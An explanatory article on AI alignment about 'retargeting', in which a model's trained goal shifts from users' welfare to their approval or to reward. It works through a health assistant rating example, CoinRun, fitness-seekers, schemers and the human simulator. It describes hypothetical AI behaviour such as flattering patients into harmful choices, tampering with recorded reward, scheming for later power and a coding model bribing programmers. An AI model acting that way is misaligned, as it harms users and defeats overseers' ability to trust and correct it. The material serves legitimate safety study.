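# When a trained goal moves from human welfare to human approval or reward

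## Goals, concepts and training signals

Retargeting is a change, during training, in what an AI model's choices depend on. People in AI alignment (the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their developers intend) worry about a model whose choices at first depend on human welfare but, by the end of training, depend on something close to it, such as people's approval or the training score itself. The action that is best for people is usually also the one they approve of, so the model's behavior may look fine throughout. The problem shows only when helping people and pleasing them require different actions.

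### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters, that produces text one small piece at a time. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting each next piece of an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The pretrained model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with a jumble of governors, executive orders and calendar facts.

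After pretraining, developers show the model good answers to imitate, then use reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, something scores it, and the algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer and score new ones accordingly. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding, an automatic grader can replace the reward model. Leading models now go through several such stages, and developers design some of them to shape the values a model acts on, as Brown and Young (2026) note in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

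The *training signal* is the score, label or comparison developers use to update the model. The *grader* is whatever produces that signal, such as a person, a reward model or a suite of software tests. Lambert describes the reward signal in human-feedback training as at best a proxy for the real objective. Even a perfect signal scores only the answer, so two quite different internal processes that produce the same answer earn the same score. An update strengthens whatever inside the network produced the high-scoring answer.

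### What it means to represent a concept

As a network processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Roughly, the network represents a concept when some pattern in the activations tracks the concept and the rest of the computation uses that pattern. Often the pattern is a direction, and moving the activations one way along it represents more of the concept. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When the researchers strengthened the activations along it, the model's text shifted toward the topic of the bridge. Some concepts take other shapes, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in several models.

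Another case in the survey bears more directly on goals. Researchers trained a small network on records of the board game Othello, then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict facts about the board from the network's activations. Probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the player or the opponent reached 99%. Someone describing the game from outside would probably have started with black and white, but the position was easiest to read from the network in terms of the closely related distinction between player and opponent. The concept an observer has in mind can therefore differ from the one a network has learned, even when the network plays sensible moves.

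A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The philosopher Harding proposed stricter criteria, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarizes: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information in its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the requirement about misrepresentation as unnecessary for diagnosing a representation. The possibility of error still matters for goals, because a medical assistant that aims at the patient's welfare may give harmful advice if it has a false belief about a drug. Correcting that fault requires a different repair than correcting an assistant that aims at something other than welfare.

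### Goal concepts

A *goal concept* is the concept inside a model on which its choices depend, in the sense that the model would choose differently if its beliefs about the thing in question were different. ("Belief" means only information that the network uses as its picture of how things stand. Nothing about consciousness follows.)

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention using a similar test. Alice waters her plants and they grow. If she were certain that they would grow anyway, she would stop watering, so she intended to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would change his plan if he were certain to get the money anyway, but not if he were certain that the car would be destroyed anyway. The loss of the car was therefore a side effect, although Bob knew it would happen.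 The test depends on what the agent believes, so someone who sets out to kill his uncle, and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle, did not intend that death.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of counterfactual to graders in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They measure how much a model's behavior shifts when they change its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

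A model can have a goal without storing it explicitly in one place. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a piece of content in a trained network is generally not carried by a single neuron, or even a set of neurons. A model's choices may depend on its beliefs through many parts of the network at once, and this dependence comes in degrees. The choices might depend heavily on beliefs about approval and slightly on beliefs about welfare, and the mix might differ between casual chat and long coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues accordingly treat the tendency to follow a grader as a property of a model on a given range of inputs.

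### A health assistant and its ratings

Suppose a company trains an assistant to give health advice. The company wants the advice to serve the patient's welfare, so welfare is the *intended concept*. But welfare is hard to observe, because the effects of advice may take months to appear and welfare depends on much besides the advice. So the company asks patients to rate each answer from one to five stars and trains the assistant on the ratings. What patients will rate highly is a *neighboring concept*, a different concept that would lead to the same action in nearly all training cases.

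In most conversations, aiming for a person's welfare and aiming for their approval lead to the same answer. When a woman asks what to do about a sprained ankle, for example, clear and accurate advice helps her recover, and she gives it five stars.

Suppose a man writes that he has taken sleeping pills every night for a year. They no longer work well, and he asks whether he can take more. He would like to hear that this is fine. An answer that serves his welfare warns him against raising the dose on his own, explains the risk and refers him to his doctor. He may well give that answer two stars, while he would probably give five to a friendly answer that tells him not to worry.

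To find the assistant's goal concept, one would change its beliefs about each thing separately and see what it tells him. Assume for simplicity that it can only approve the extra pills or warn against them:

| What the assistant believes about approving the extra pills | If its choice depends on welfare | If its choice depends on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and patients rate it highly | Warns | Approves |
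| Harmful, and patients rate it badly | Warns | Warns |
| Harmless, and patients rate it highly | Approves | Approves |
| Harmless, and patients rate it badly | Approves | Warns |

When harm and bad ratings go together, the two assistants give identical advice, and almost all cases in ordinary training are like this. Their advice differs only in the top and bottom rows. The top row is also where the training signal is wrong, because the answer that earns high star ratings is the one the company would least like the man to get.

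### The CoinRun agent

The best-known demonstration that an agent can behave correctly in training and still have the wrong goal uses CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on many generated levels in which the coin always lay at the far right end, against a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent handled the obstacles as competently as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

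"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not. In one experiment, agents trained on game levels with a coin always at the end kept running to the end when the coin was moved elsewhere. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents miss it much less often.

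Counting coins can hide the failure, since an agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. According to the paper, this small difference could plausibly be due only to the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

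Langosco and colleagues have some evidence against the reading that their agent's goal was the coin and it merely failed to recognize the coin in an unfamiliar place. The agent had an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it at any stage, even at the end, where coins had always been. But when the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far, leaving the spot where the critic's estimate was highest. The actor and the critic therefore had different proxies within one system, which is a good reason not to build a single stored goal into the definition.

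Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Two settings of a network's parameters can both score well on the training data and behave differently elsewhere, and which of them training finds depends on chance and on what the network learns most easily. Their definition, like the one above, does not need an internal representation of a goal. It asks whether the model's behavior amounts to performing some task well. They also describe a hypothetical coding model that comes rather close to the health assistant. Programmers compare the changes it proposes to their software and merge the good ones. They want useful features, and the model actually pursues clicks on the "merge" button. For a long time, writing useful features is the best way to get clicks. (In the story this ends with the model stealing money to bribe programmers.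 Shah and colleagues say that they do not expect events to go as written.)

The reward in CoinRun was correct, and the agent lost reward by running past the coin, whereas the health assistant gains stars by reassuring the man with the sleeping pills. CoinRun therefore supports the claim that good behavior in training doesn't show which goal a model has learned, but it isn't evidence that training favors the goal of pleasing the grader. If training does favor that goal, the reason has to be that approval predicts the training signal better than welfare does.

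### What counts as retargeting

*Retargeting* is a change during training in which choices that depended on one concept come to depend on a closely related one. Showing that it happened in the health assistant would require at least two checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save partway through training. If retargeting had occurred, changing the model's beliefs about what harms patients would change its advice in the earlier checkpoint. In the later one, those beliefs would have much less effect, and the advice would depend mainly on the model's beliefs about ratings.

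A model can also learn the wrong concept from the start, in which case its goal never switched. The CoinRun agent is probably an example, since nothing suggests that it ever tracked the coin. The distinction matters because an existing goal affects what later training does. Brown and Young trained small agents in mazes to reach an object of a certain color and shape, then trained most of them again on a different object, and tested all 108 on 276 pairs of objects. After the second stage, the retrained agents still valued features from the first, even colors or shapes that were no longer part of the goal. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agents also valued the new feature much less than they would have otherwise. If something similar holds for language models, an established concern for welfare could hinder a new dependence on approval, which would be evidence against easy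 retargeting. Whether it does hold is very uncertain, because these were toy mazes and the researchers openly switched the rewarded object between stages, whereas the health company never changes what it rewards.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader. It is a behavior that can occur without any concept of a grader. Højmark and colleagues mention an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled endlessly, crashing into targets for points, and never finished the race. They do not count this as reward seeking, which they define as requiring the model to represent its grader and act on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Likewise, the health assistant might learn to reassure people without good reason because reassuring answers got more stars, even if it has no beliefs about stars. Conversely, an assistant that has fully retargeted to ratings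 still gives the woman with the sprained ankle excellent advice, without exploiting any flaw in the grader.

Finally, a model may give bad advice because it has lost some competence. Shah and colleagues distinguish this from a wrong goal using an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully past every obstacle, collecting penalties all the way. Only the second result counts as a wrong goal, because their definition requires that the model still be capable of the intended task in the new situation. A simple but inconclusive check for the health assistant is to ask it the question about the pills as a pharmacology exam question. If it names the danger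 there and still tells the man not to worry, its bad advice is not due to ignorance.

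## How welfare, approval, the grader's judgment and reward differ

Besides welfare and star ratings, the health assistant's choices could come to depend on several other things that lie between a piece of advice and the change that training makes to the assistant.

### From the outcome to the weight update

Suppose the company trains a reward model on past ratings and uses it to score new answers. There are then six things to keep apart:

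1. *Welfare* is how the patient's life actually goes as a result of the advice.
2. *Belief* is how well the patient thinks the advice serves them.
3. *Approval* is the number of stars the patient gives.
4. *The grader's verdict* is the reward model's score for the answer. (If the company trained directly on the stars, verdict and approval would be the same thing.)
5. *The recorded reward* is the number that the training software stores for the answer and reads when it calculates the update.
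6. *The weight update* is the resulting change to the model's parameters, or weights.

Each of these usually influences the next. A patient who sleeps better tends to think the advice was good, and a patient who thinks so tends to give more stars. But the link between the outcome and the patient's belief is weak, because patients usually rate an answer as soon as they have read it. There is no outcome yet, so their belief depends on how the answer reads.

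In *RLHS* (2025), participants rated their satisfaction with a model, saw information about how things would turn out, and then rated it again. Satisfaction with a model trained on immediate feedback fell sharply. Another model was trained on feedback from raters who had seen simulated outcomes. It scored marginally lower than the first model on the immediate ratings but higher on the later ones. Even a later rating is only a better-informed belief, so the study treats participants' true utility as a separate quantity.

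Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) draws a similar distinction between a person's well-being, or what is objectively best for them, and their revealed preferences, or what their behavior shows they prefer. People can prefer things that harm them because they don't know the effects, are addicted, give the future very little weight or want to hurt themselves. Any of the first three could apply to the man who wants more sleeping pills. Gabriel also considers what people would want if they were rational and informed, and finds that this can conflict with their well-being too, because someone can know all the facts, reason well and still want something harmful.

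### Cases that tell the concepts apart

For each adjacent pair of concepts there is some case in which they recommend different actions:

| Concepts | Situation | A model following the earlier concept | A model following the later concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, belief | A man asks whether he can take more sleeping pills, and would believe a reassuring answer | Warns him | Reassures him |
| Belief, approval | A patient gives five stars to anyone who asks for them, whatever she thinks of the advice | Answers her question and stops | Adds a plea for five stars |
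| Approval, verdict | Patients prefer short answers about hay fever, but the reward model wrongly scores long ones higher | Writes a short answer | Writes a long answer |
| Verdict, recorded reward | A bug lets the assistant overwrite the number that the training software has stored | Writes the answer that the reward model scores highest | Overwrites the number |
| Recorded reward, weight update | One answer will certainly earn 1. Another has a 20% chance of earning 10 and otherwise earns 0. Rewards above 1 produce no larger update than 1 does | Gambles on the 10 | Takes the certain 1 |

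The bug in the fourth row is more complicated if developers keep a log of rewards for their own use, separate from the number the algorithm reads. A model whose goal is to raise the logged number would then tamper with a different file from a model whose goal is to raise the number used in the update.

Many training algorithms have a ceiling like the one in the last row. They limit how far one step can change the probability of an action, usually to around 20%, according to Alex Mallen in *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research. Beyond some point, more reward doesn't produce a larger update. In the table, the gamble has an expected reward of 2, twice that of the safe answer, but it strengthens the model's behavior only one time in five.

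### How concepts become neighbors

The simplest reason two concepts lead to the same action is that one is evidence for the other. The company uses stars because patients who benefit tend to give more of them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) defends this use of preferences in general, because people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, which makes the preferences evidence of all three. But the evidence is misleading in some predictable cases. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the everyday example of a person who clicks on a link without benefiting from it. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, as Gabriel notes, so a patient who has put up with pain for years may give five stars to advice that leaves her in pain.

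Concepts can also be neighbors because one is a means to the other. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health, in which case a helpful assistant would look for healthier ice cream. The assistant can't tell her reason from the choice alone.

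To make this precise, they write *r* for the reward a situation has in itself, and *V\** for its value, which is roughly how much better than average things will go from there on if the agent acts as well as possible. A learned reward *conflates* the two if, after rescaling and shifting, it equals

(1 − β) *r* + β *V\**

for some β above 0 and up to 1. Their central example has three states. In a waiting state the agent gets nothing, and each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. Success takes it to a stepping stone, which costs 1 per step. From there it can stay put or move on to the goal, which pays a large reward *M* and sends it back to the waiting state.

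Take *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01. The best strategy is always to keep moving, which earns about 0.97 per step on average, although the agent spends 98% of its time waiting. Now suppose the learned reward wrongly pays 5 for being on the stepping stone. By that measure, staying there forever earns 5 per step, while moving on earns only about 1.03. So the agent stays, and its true average is −1, the worst that any strategy can do in this environment. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however slight, the same thing happens once *M* is large enough and ε small enough. (This is weaker than it may sound. For a given *M* and ε, a sufficiently small conflation can still be harmless.)

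Common ways of learning a reward from human choices can produce substantial conflation. They assume that someone comparing two short stretches of behavior adds up the reward within each, but people also care about where each stretch leads. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward equals *V\** plus a constant, given unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states. With this complete conflation and an ε of 0.01, the agent in the example gets stuck even if *M* is only slightly above 1.

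In earlier experiments, researchers trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The agent went to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely, because it received learned reward for being close to success and completing the level would have ended the game. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward without catching him.

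The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition is probably too restrictive to hold exactly in real settings. They expect problems more broadly where the valuable state is hard to revisit and a merely useful one is easy to stay in. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. It keeps asking for one more minute and never builds up to the longer periods that would cure the patient, because a cured patient leaves. For the health assistant, the means could be trust, since patients who trust it are more likely to follow its advice. A grader that rewarded trust itself could produce an assistant that patients adore but that never gets them off the pills. In all of these cases, however, the grader actually rewards the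 means. The cases show how approval and welfare can diverge when the reward is wrong, but they don't show whether a model that once aimed at welfare would change its goal.

Finally, two concepts may have a common cause. Clear advice about a sprained ankle helps the ankle heal and also earns a five-star rating, but the rating comes before the healing, so neither has to cause the other. A model could aim at either one by giving clear advice. The two stop rising together when something affects only one of them, such as flattery, which raises the rating without helping the ankle. Showing raters the eventual outcome would help, because their ratings would then depend on the healing too, but it wouldn't stop a model that can overwrite its recorded reward from doing so.

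### Fitness-seekers

Much of the writing on this subject focuses on models that seek reward. Redwood Research argues that several similar kinds of model are about as plausible, and calls the whole family *fitness-seekers*. A fitness-seeker aims to influence what the finished model does, or aims for a close cause of that influence, such as reward. The idea comes from Mallen's behavioral selection model, which holds that training strengthens whatever patterns in a model lead to their own selection. Fixed habits, such as hardcoding the answer to a faulty software test, don't count as fitness-seeking.

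The most familiar kind of reward-seeking AI wants a high reward for the current *episode*, the set of actions that share a reward. If a patient rates a whole conversation at the end, the assistant's messages all belong to one episode. If the company then asks the assistant to check its own advice for mistakes and scores that check separately, the check is a new episode. An assistant that cared only about the current reward would have no reason to defend its earlier advice during the check.

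Another member cares about *return*, which is what reinforcement learning actually uses to strengthen an individual action. The return at step *t* is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later ones counting for less:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

where γ is a discount factor. With a single reward at the end, which is standard for language models, every action gets the same return, on Redwood Research's account, so a return-seeker and an episode-reward seeker act identically. They can differ when the algorithm treats actions within an episode unequally, for example by capping the update for each action separately.

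A *deployment influence-seeker* aims to be the model that is used after release, and it will give up reward to achieve this. Suppose the company credibly offers the assistant a high reward for openly dangerous advice. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the company will retrain it afterwards. The influence-seeker declines, just as an assistant that cares about patients would. Its goal is one step past the end of the chain, because a weight update matters to it only if the resulting model gets used.

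Redwood Research also mentions a stranger possibility, an AI that thinks of itself as a helpful assistant but has come to believe in training that users want whatever gets rewarded. It would act much like a reward-seeker, but its goal would be to do what the user wants, and it would be mistaken about what that is. If someone convinced it that the man with the sleeping pills didn't want false comfort, it might well warn him, whereas a true reward-seeker would have no reason to change its answer.

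Real models are unlikely to match any of these types exactly. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) attributes much of the risk to AIs that are only partly fitness-seeking and otherwise benign. It also describes fitness-seekers as safer in several ways than the classic scheming AI. Different copies generally don't share a goal, and many would be satisfied with something their developers could easily provide.

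### Wanting reward for itself or for a further end

Two models can work equally hard for reward for different reasons. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes models that value some part of the reward process for its own sake (a terminal goal) from *schemers*, which seek reward because they expect it to bring them, or other AIs, more power later (an instrumental goal).

The test that showed why Bob burned down his garage can also distinguish a schemer from a terminal reward-seeker. If both became certain that their scores had no effect after the current episode, the schemer would lose its reason to pursue them, while the terminal reward-seeker would continue. Offering reward for openly dangerous advice also distinguishes them, because a schemer that expects to be retrained for giving it has good reason to refuse.

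During training, a schemer's reasoning about why it wants reward may never change what it does, because seeking reward is always the best choice. Redwood Research suggests that this unused reasoning could atrophy, leaving a model that simply seeks reward or influence. That would also change what the model's choices depend on, though its original goal had nothing to do with welfare.

Carlsmith describes a third type, the *training saint*, which directly pursues the goal that the reward process specifies. If training rewards an agent for collecting gold coins, a training saint wants gold coins. Roughly, a reward process specifies a goal if pursuing that goal would earn reward across a very wide range of possible situations while the process stays the same. By this definition, the health company's training arguably specifies the goal of pleasing patients, since an answer that pleases a patient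 but harms him still earns a high reward. The company intends something else, but its intention isn't part of the reward process. An assistant can therefore learn the goal it was trained on and still give terrible advice.

### One wrong concept or a lucky balance

All the models so far have had a single goal concept, or nearly so. The alignment researcher Nate Soares distinguishes this from a case where the AI has no such concept. He imagines two AIs that seem to make people happy during training by telling jokes, bringing flowers and listening to their troubles. One pursues a single concept of happiness, which fits the human one in ordinary life but fails at the extremes. Once it is powerful enough, it locks people in cells and keeps them on opiates. The other has a mixture of drives, such as basic desires for energy and memory, which happened to balance out as kindness in training without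 its ever trying to make anyone happy. With more power, it loses that balance and spends most of its resources on other things.

Developers have to fix the AI with the wrong concept by making its concept match the intended one even in extreme cases, while the AI with the mixture has to be made to pursue one particular concept at all. Soares worries that people who confuse these problems will expect the problem to go away as AIs become more intelligent. An intelligent AI will presumably understand that drugged prisoners don't count as happy people, but this makes no difference unless its choices depend on that understanding.

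A health assistant of the mixed kind might tend to add a warning whenever it sees the name of a drug, to soften bad news and to match the patient's mood. In most conversations these tendencies would produce good advice. When the man asks about his pills, the answer would depend on which tendency was stronger, and changing the assistant's beliefs about harm or ratings might hardly affect it. Such an assistant has no single concept to retarget, and the nearest equivalent is a change in the relative strength of its tendencies. Soares notes that an AI could have both problems at once, with one wrong concept among several unrelated drives.

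### Approval as the intended goal

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, proposed in 2014 to make approval the intended goal, rather than something a model might pursue by mistake. His *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that picks whichever action its human operator would, on reflection, consider best. The operator's judgment is about an action the agent has not yet taken, and the operator may never express it, so it differs from the stars a patient gives after reading an answer.

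Christiano proposed approval-directed agents mainly because a mistake in setting one up should do less damage. If developers give a powerful agent a slightly wrong goal for the world, it has a reason to conceal the error and resist correction. If an operator is apathetic and judges actions carelessly, an approval-directed agent does lackluster work, and someone notices. The drawback is that the agent can be no better than the operator's judgment. In chess, for example, it would choose moves the operator thinks are good, even when it could have found better ones. Christiano suggested improving the operator along with the agent, for instance by having earlier AIs help the operator.

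In 2026 Steven Byrnes defended the idea of an agent that wants a person's approval against the objection that it would have every reason to deceive that person, though he thinks Christiano's methods for building such agents would not work very well. Following a suggestion by Abram Demski, he distinguishes an agent that tries to bring about a favorable judgment later from one that consults the person's present judgment while choosing a plan. A plan to brainwash the operator would get excellent ratings once it had succeeded, but she would reject it now, so only the first kind of agent would have a reason to choose it. Byrnes thinks human pride works in a similar way. Someone who admires a scrupulously honest mentor, and is proud of being honest himself, usually won't trick the mentor into thinking well of him. Imagining what the mentor would think of the trick puts him off, even if he is sure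 he would get away with it.

Byrnes means the approval of an imagined judge, which the agent has learned and consults in the present. He names two unsolved problems: the imagined judge may differ from the real person, and it can't assess ideas that the real person wouldn't understand. He says he doesn't know whether any of this leads to safe AI. The first problem seems more serious for the health company, because if the imagined judge drifted toward favoring whatever earns stars, nothing in training would correct it.

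Considered approval gives the right answer about the sleeping pills, because once the man understood the danger, he would presumably approve of the warning he had wanted to give two stars. But it still differs from welfare. A patient who understands her situation completely may refuse a treatment that would do her good. An assistant that aimed at her considered approval would accept her refusal, while one that aimed only at her welfare might keep pressing her. Some people will prefer considered approval for this reason. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* would still object to targeting preferences at all, since it treats them as proxies for values.

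If the company chose considered approval as its intended concept, retargeting would still be a risk. The goal could shift to a neighboring concept, the approval patients express on the spot, because the star ratings would track that more closely than what the same patients would say after thinking it over.

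## Why a neighboring concept can predict the training signal better

Star ratings follow what patients like more closely than what helps them. Several alignment researchers think that a difference like this can be enough to make training replace the intended concept with its neighbor. Spelled out, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Graders make systematic errors, so the training signal departs from the intended concept in ways that a model can predict.
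2. The model already represents what graders believe and like.
3. That concept is about as easy for the model to use as the intended one.
4. Training strengthens whatever predicts the signal best, or earns the most of it.
5. Therefore the neighboring concept displaces the intended one.

Most of this argument comes from essays and online discussions, and nobody has proved it. The first two premises are hard to deny if the model is a capable language model. The third and fourth depend on how neural networks learn, which researchers understand much less well.

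### Errors that follow a pattern

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of the argument in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, on the website Arbital. Someone wants an AI to have a goal about gloves, so they hold a glove in front of its webcam and press a button to label it as a positive example. The AI might learn the concept of a glove, or it might learn the concept of an image that looks like a glove, which would let it achieve its goal by putting a monitor showing gloves in front of its webcam. It might also learn to predict when the person presses the button, since the label records only that press. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, quote Yudkowsky's conclusion that the best possible classifier of the labels will always take that person into account.

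Yudkowsky later made a similar point about human feedback in a list of reasons to expect powerful AI to be lethal. He argued that human raters make regular errors that can be described briefly, so the best explanation of their ratings is a psychological one that also predicts the errors. He considers this a fact about the environment that doesn't depend on which learning algorithm developers use. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a dialogue between Eli Tyre and the alignment researcher John Wentworth, starts from this argument.

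The argument works only if the errors are regular. Neither welfare nor approval predicts when patients will tap the wrong star by accident, but if patients consistently mark down unwelcome warnings, approval predicts the lower ratings and welfare doesn't. Wentworth gives everyday examples of predictable misjudgment, partly from his memory of a textbook on well-being. Lines might take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only about 30% of what he remembers of it. People also seem to underestimate how much a long commute will affect their happiness. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) adds that people like quick fixes, such as taking more sleeping pills, that have long-term costs.

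Tyre asks why a reward that is a little off should be catastrophic. Wentworth answers that an approximation is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are spectacularly wrong in some situations. How wrong the ratings are matters more for how much harm a retargeted model would do than for whether retargeting happens, because even a small error favors the concept that predicts it.

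Cotra's *Appendices* to the same essay accept that a more varied group of graders could help somewhat, since a model that is unsure who will rate its answer has less opportunity to play to that person's biases. But the model could pick up cues about the rater, and some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone, so the graders' errors may not all cancel out. If the health company added doctors to its raters, they would presumably score the warning about the pills well, but they would probably still prefer an answer that agreed with their own medical opinions, including the mistaken ones.

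### What the model knows about its graders

Much of the text in pretraining shows people praising things, complaining and making mistakes. A model can predict this text better if it represents what the writers believe and like. A model that can write a convincing scene between a doctor and a disappointed patient already represents beliefs and preferences well enough to satisfy the second premise.

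Cotra imagines a system capable enough to automate scientific research, and she expects it to know a great deal about its raters. She compares it to an English major who knows how their professor's politics affect essay grades. The system would learn from the feedback itself what raters look for and what they fail to understand.

Pretraining should also give a model some concept of welfare, and Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) describes how this might still lead training to the intended concept. Networks that learn only by prediction often develop a simple representation of trees without being told what a tree is. Wentworth attributes this to "tree" being a *natural abstraction*, which summarizes what matters about an object for predicting things far away from it and leaves out details such as the exact pattern of the bark. He estimates about a 70% chance that a broad class of networks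 trained for prediction would have a similarly simple representation of human values.

Suppose a network does have a simple representation of human values, and developers then train it on data about what people want. The data are only a proxy for human values, but if they are noisy enough, the network can't work out how the developers collected them, and its existing concept of human values is the easiest way to predict them fairly well. The plan requires data good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal the collection process. A few hundred star ratings might meet both conditions, while a few million would make it very clear that patients dislike warnings. Wentworth was not sure that any data would meet both. He gave the plan a 10–20% chance of working if the network had the simple representation, and about 10% overall in the short term.

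A reader replied that a network extremely good at prediction would also have concepts for what people *say* they value, probably several for different groups. If the training data come from what people say, one of those concepts will match the data better than the concept of human values does. Wentworth basically agreed, and said this was the reason for his low probability.

Approval is an ordinary concept with a common word for it, and predicting people constantly requires it. Training that selects a natural concept close to the ratings could therefore select approval instead of welfare. A defender of his original hope could answer that natural concepts are sparse, so this training will find little besides welfare. But that answer works only if the alternatives are all strange, artificial concepts, such as welfare on weekdays and approval on weekends.

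### The human simulator

The third premise is about how easy the two concepts are to use. Christiano and colleagues, writing for the Alignment Research Center, studied this by imagining an AI that operates the defenses of a vault containing a diamond. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a robber take the diamond and feed a false picture to the camera. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, even though the people watching will see nothing wrong.

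The researchers want to ask the AI whether the diamond is really there, so they add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* finds the predictor's own representation of where the diamond is and puts it into words. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answer about an untouched vault, but if the robber has fooled the camera, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

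If the people labeling the training cases ever make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores better than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside because the problem remains without them. With perfect labels, the two reporters tie, and then it matters which is simpler.

The direct translator may be simpler than the human simulator when the predictor is simple, because it only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, whereas the simulator has to specify how people reason. But the translator can get more complex as the predictor does, while the simulator's complexity depends only on people. If the predictor represents the world as low-level physics, a translator that reports how many people are in a room has to get from fields to atoms to molecules to rigid bodies and then to people. At some point it is simpler to imitate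 a person. The reporter may also not have to learn much of the simulator from scratch, since a predictor that models the world well probably contains a model of people that the reporter can reuse.

The translator is more likely to have an advantage in computation time. The predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond, so the translator may be able to look up the answer, while the simulator has to reason through the video as a person would. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a well-chosen set of hard questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

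These worst-case arguments are meant to find any situation in which a training method could fail, and they provide little evidence about how likely that situation is. A health assistant that learned most of what it knows from human writing probably represents illness and recovery in roughly human terms, so using its concept of welfare should not require a long translation. The vault example still shows that the intended concept may not be the simpler one.

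### How honesty loses in a toy chatbot

Skade's *What Values May an AI Learn?* follows a single value through the training of an example chatbot with three parts. An actor proposes text, a model predicts how the user will respond, and a critic reads the model's internal activations to estimate how much reward the text will get. If the estimate is high, the chatbot sends the text. A person then gives the reward based on whether the answer looks honest, helpful and harmless.

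Early in training, the critic uses crude signs, such as whether the model predicts that the user will reply with a word like "great." Later it can use more of what the model represents. The person gives low reward to statements they can tell are false, so a mismatch between the text and what the model represents as true helps predict low reward. The critic learns to lower its estimate when it detects a mismatch, and the chatbot becomes more honest.

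Then the chatbot makes a false statement that the user doesn't catch. The critic's honesty pattern predicts low reward, but the reward is high, so the update weakens the pattern. The reverse can also happen, when the chatbot says something true and the user wrongly marks it down.

Conflict with the *user's* beliefs is a better sign. To predict replies, the model needs beliefs about what the user believes, and it probably already compares the text with them. A critic that lowers its estimate when the text conflicts with the user's beliefs is right wherever the honesty pattern was right, and it also gets the exceptions right. It doesn't seem much more complex, since both patterns compare the text with a set of beliefs that the model already has. On Skade's account, it therefore outcompetes honesty, which may never develop.

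The same reasoning may favor welfare even less. Skade suggests that "what the human wants" means something like what they would want if they knew all the consequences, which is more complex than whether they will like a text. To aim at the patient's welfare, the health assistant has to estimate what the pills will do to him over the next few months, whereas aiming at his approval only requires estimating how he will react to a paragraph.

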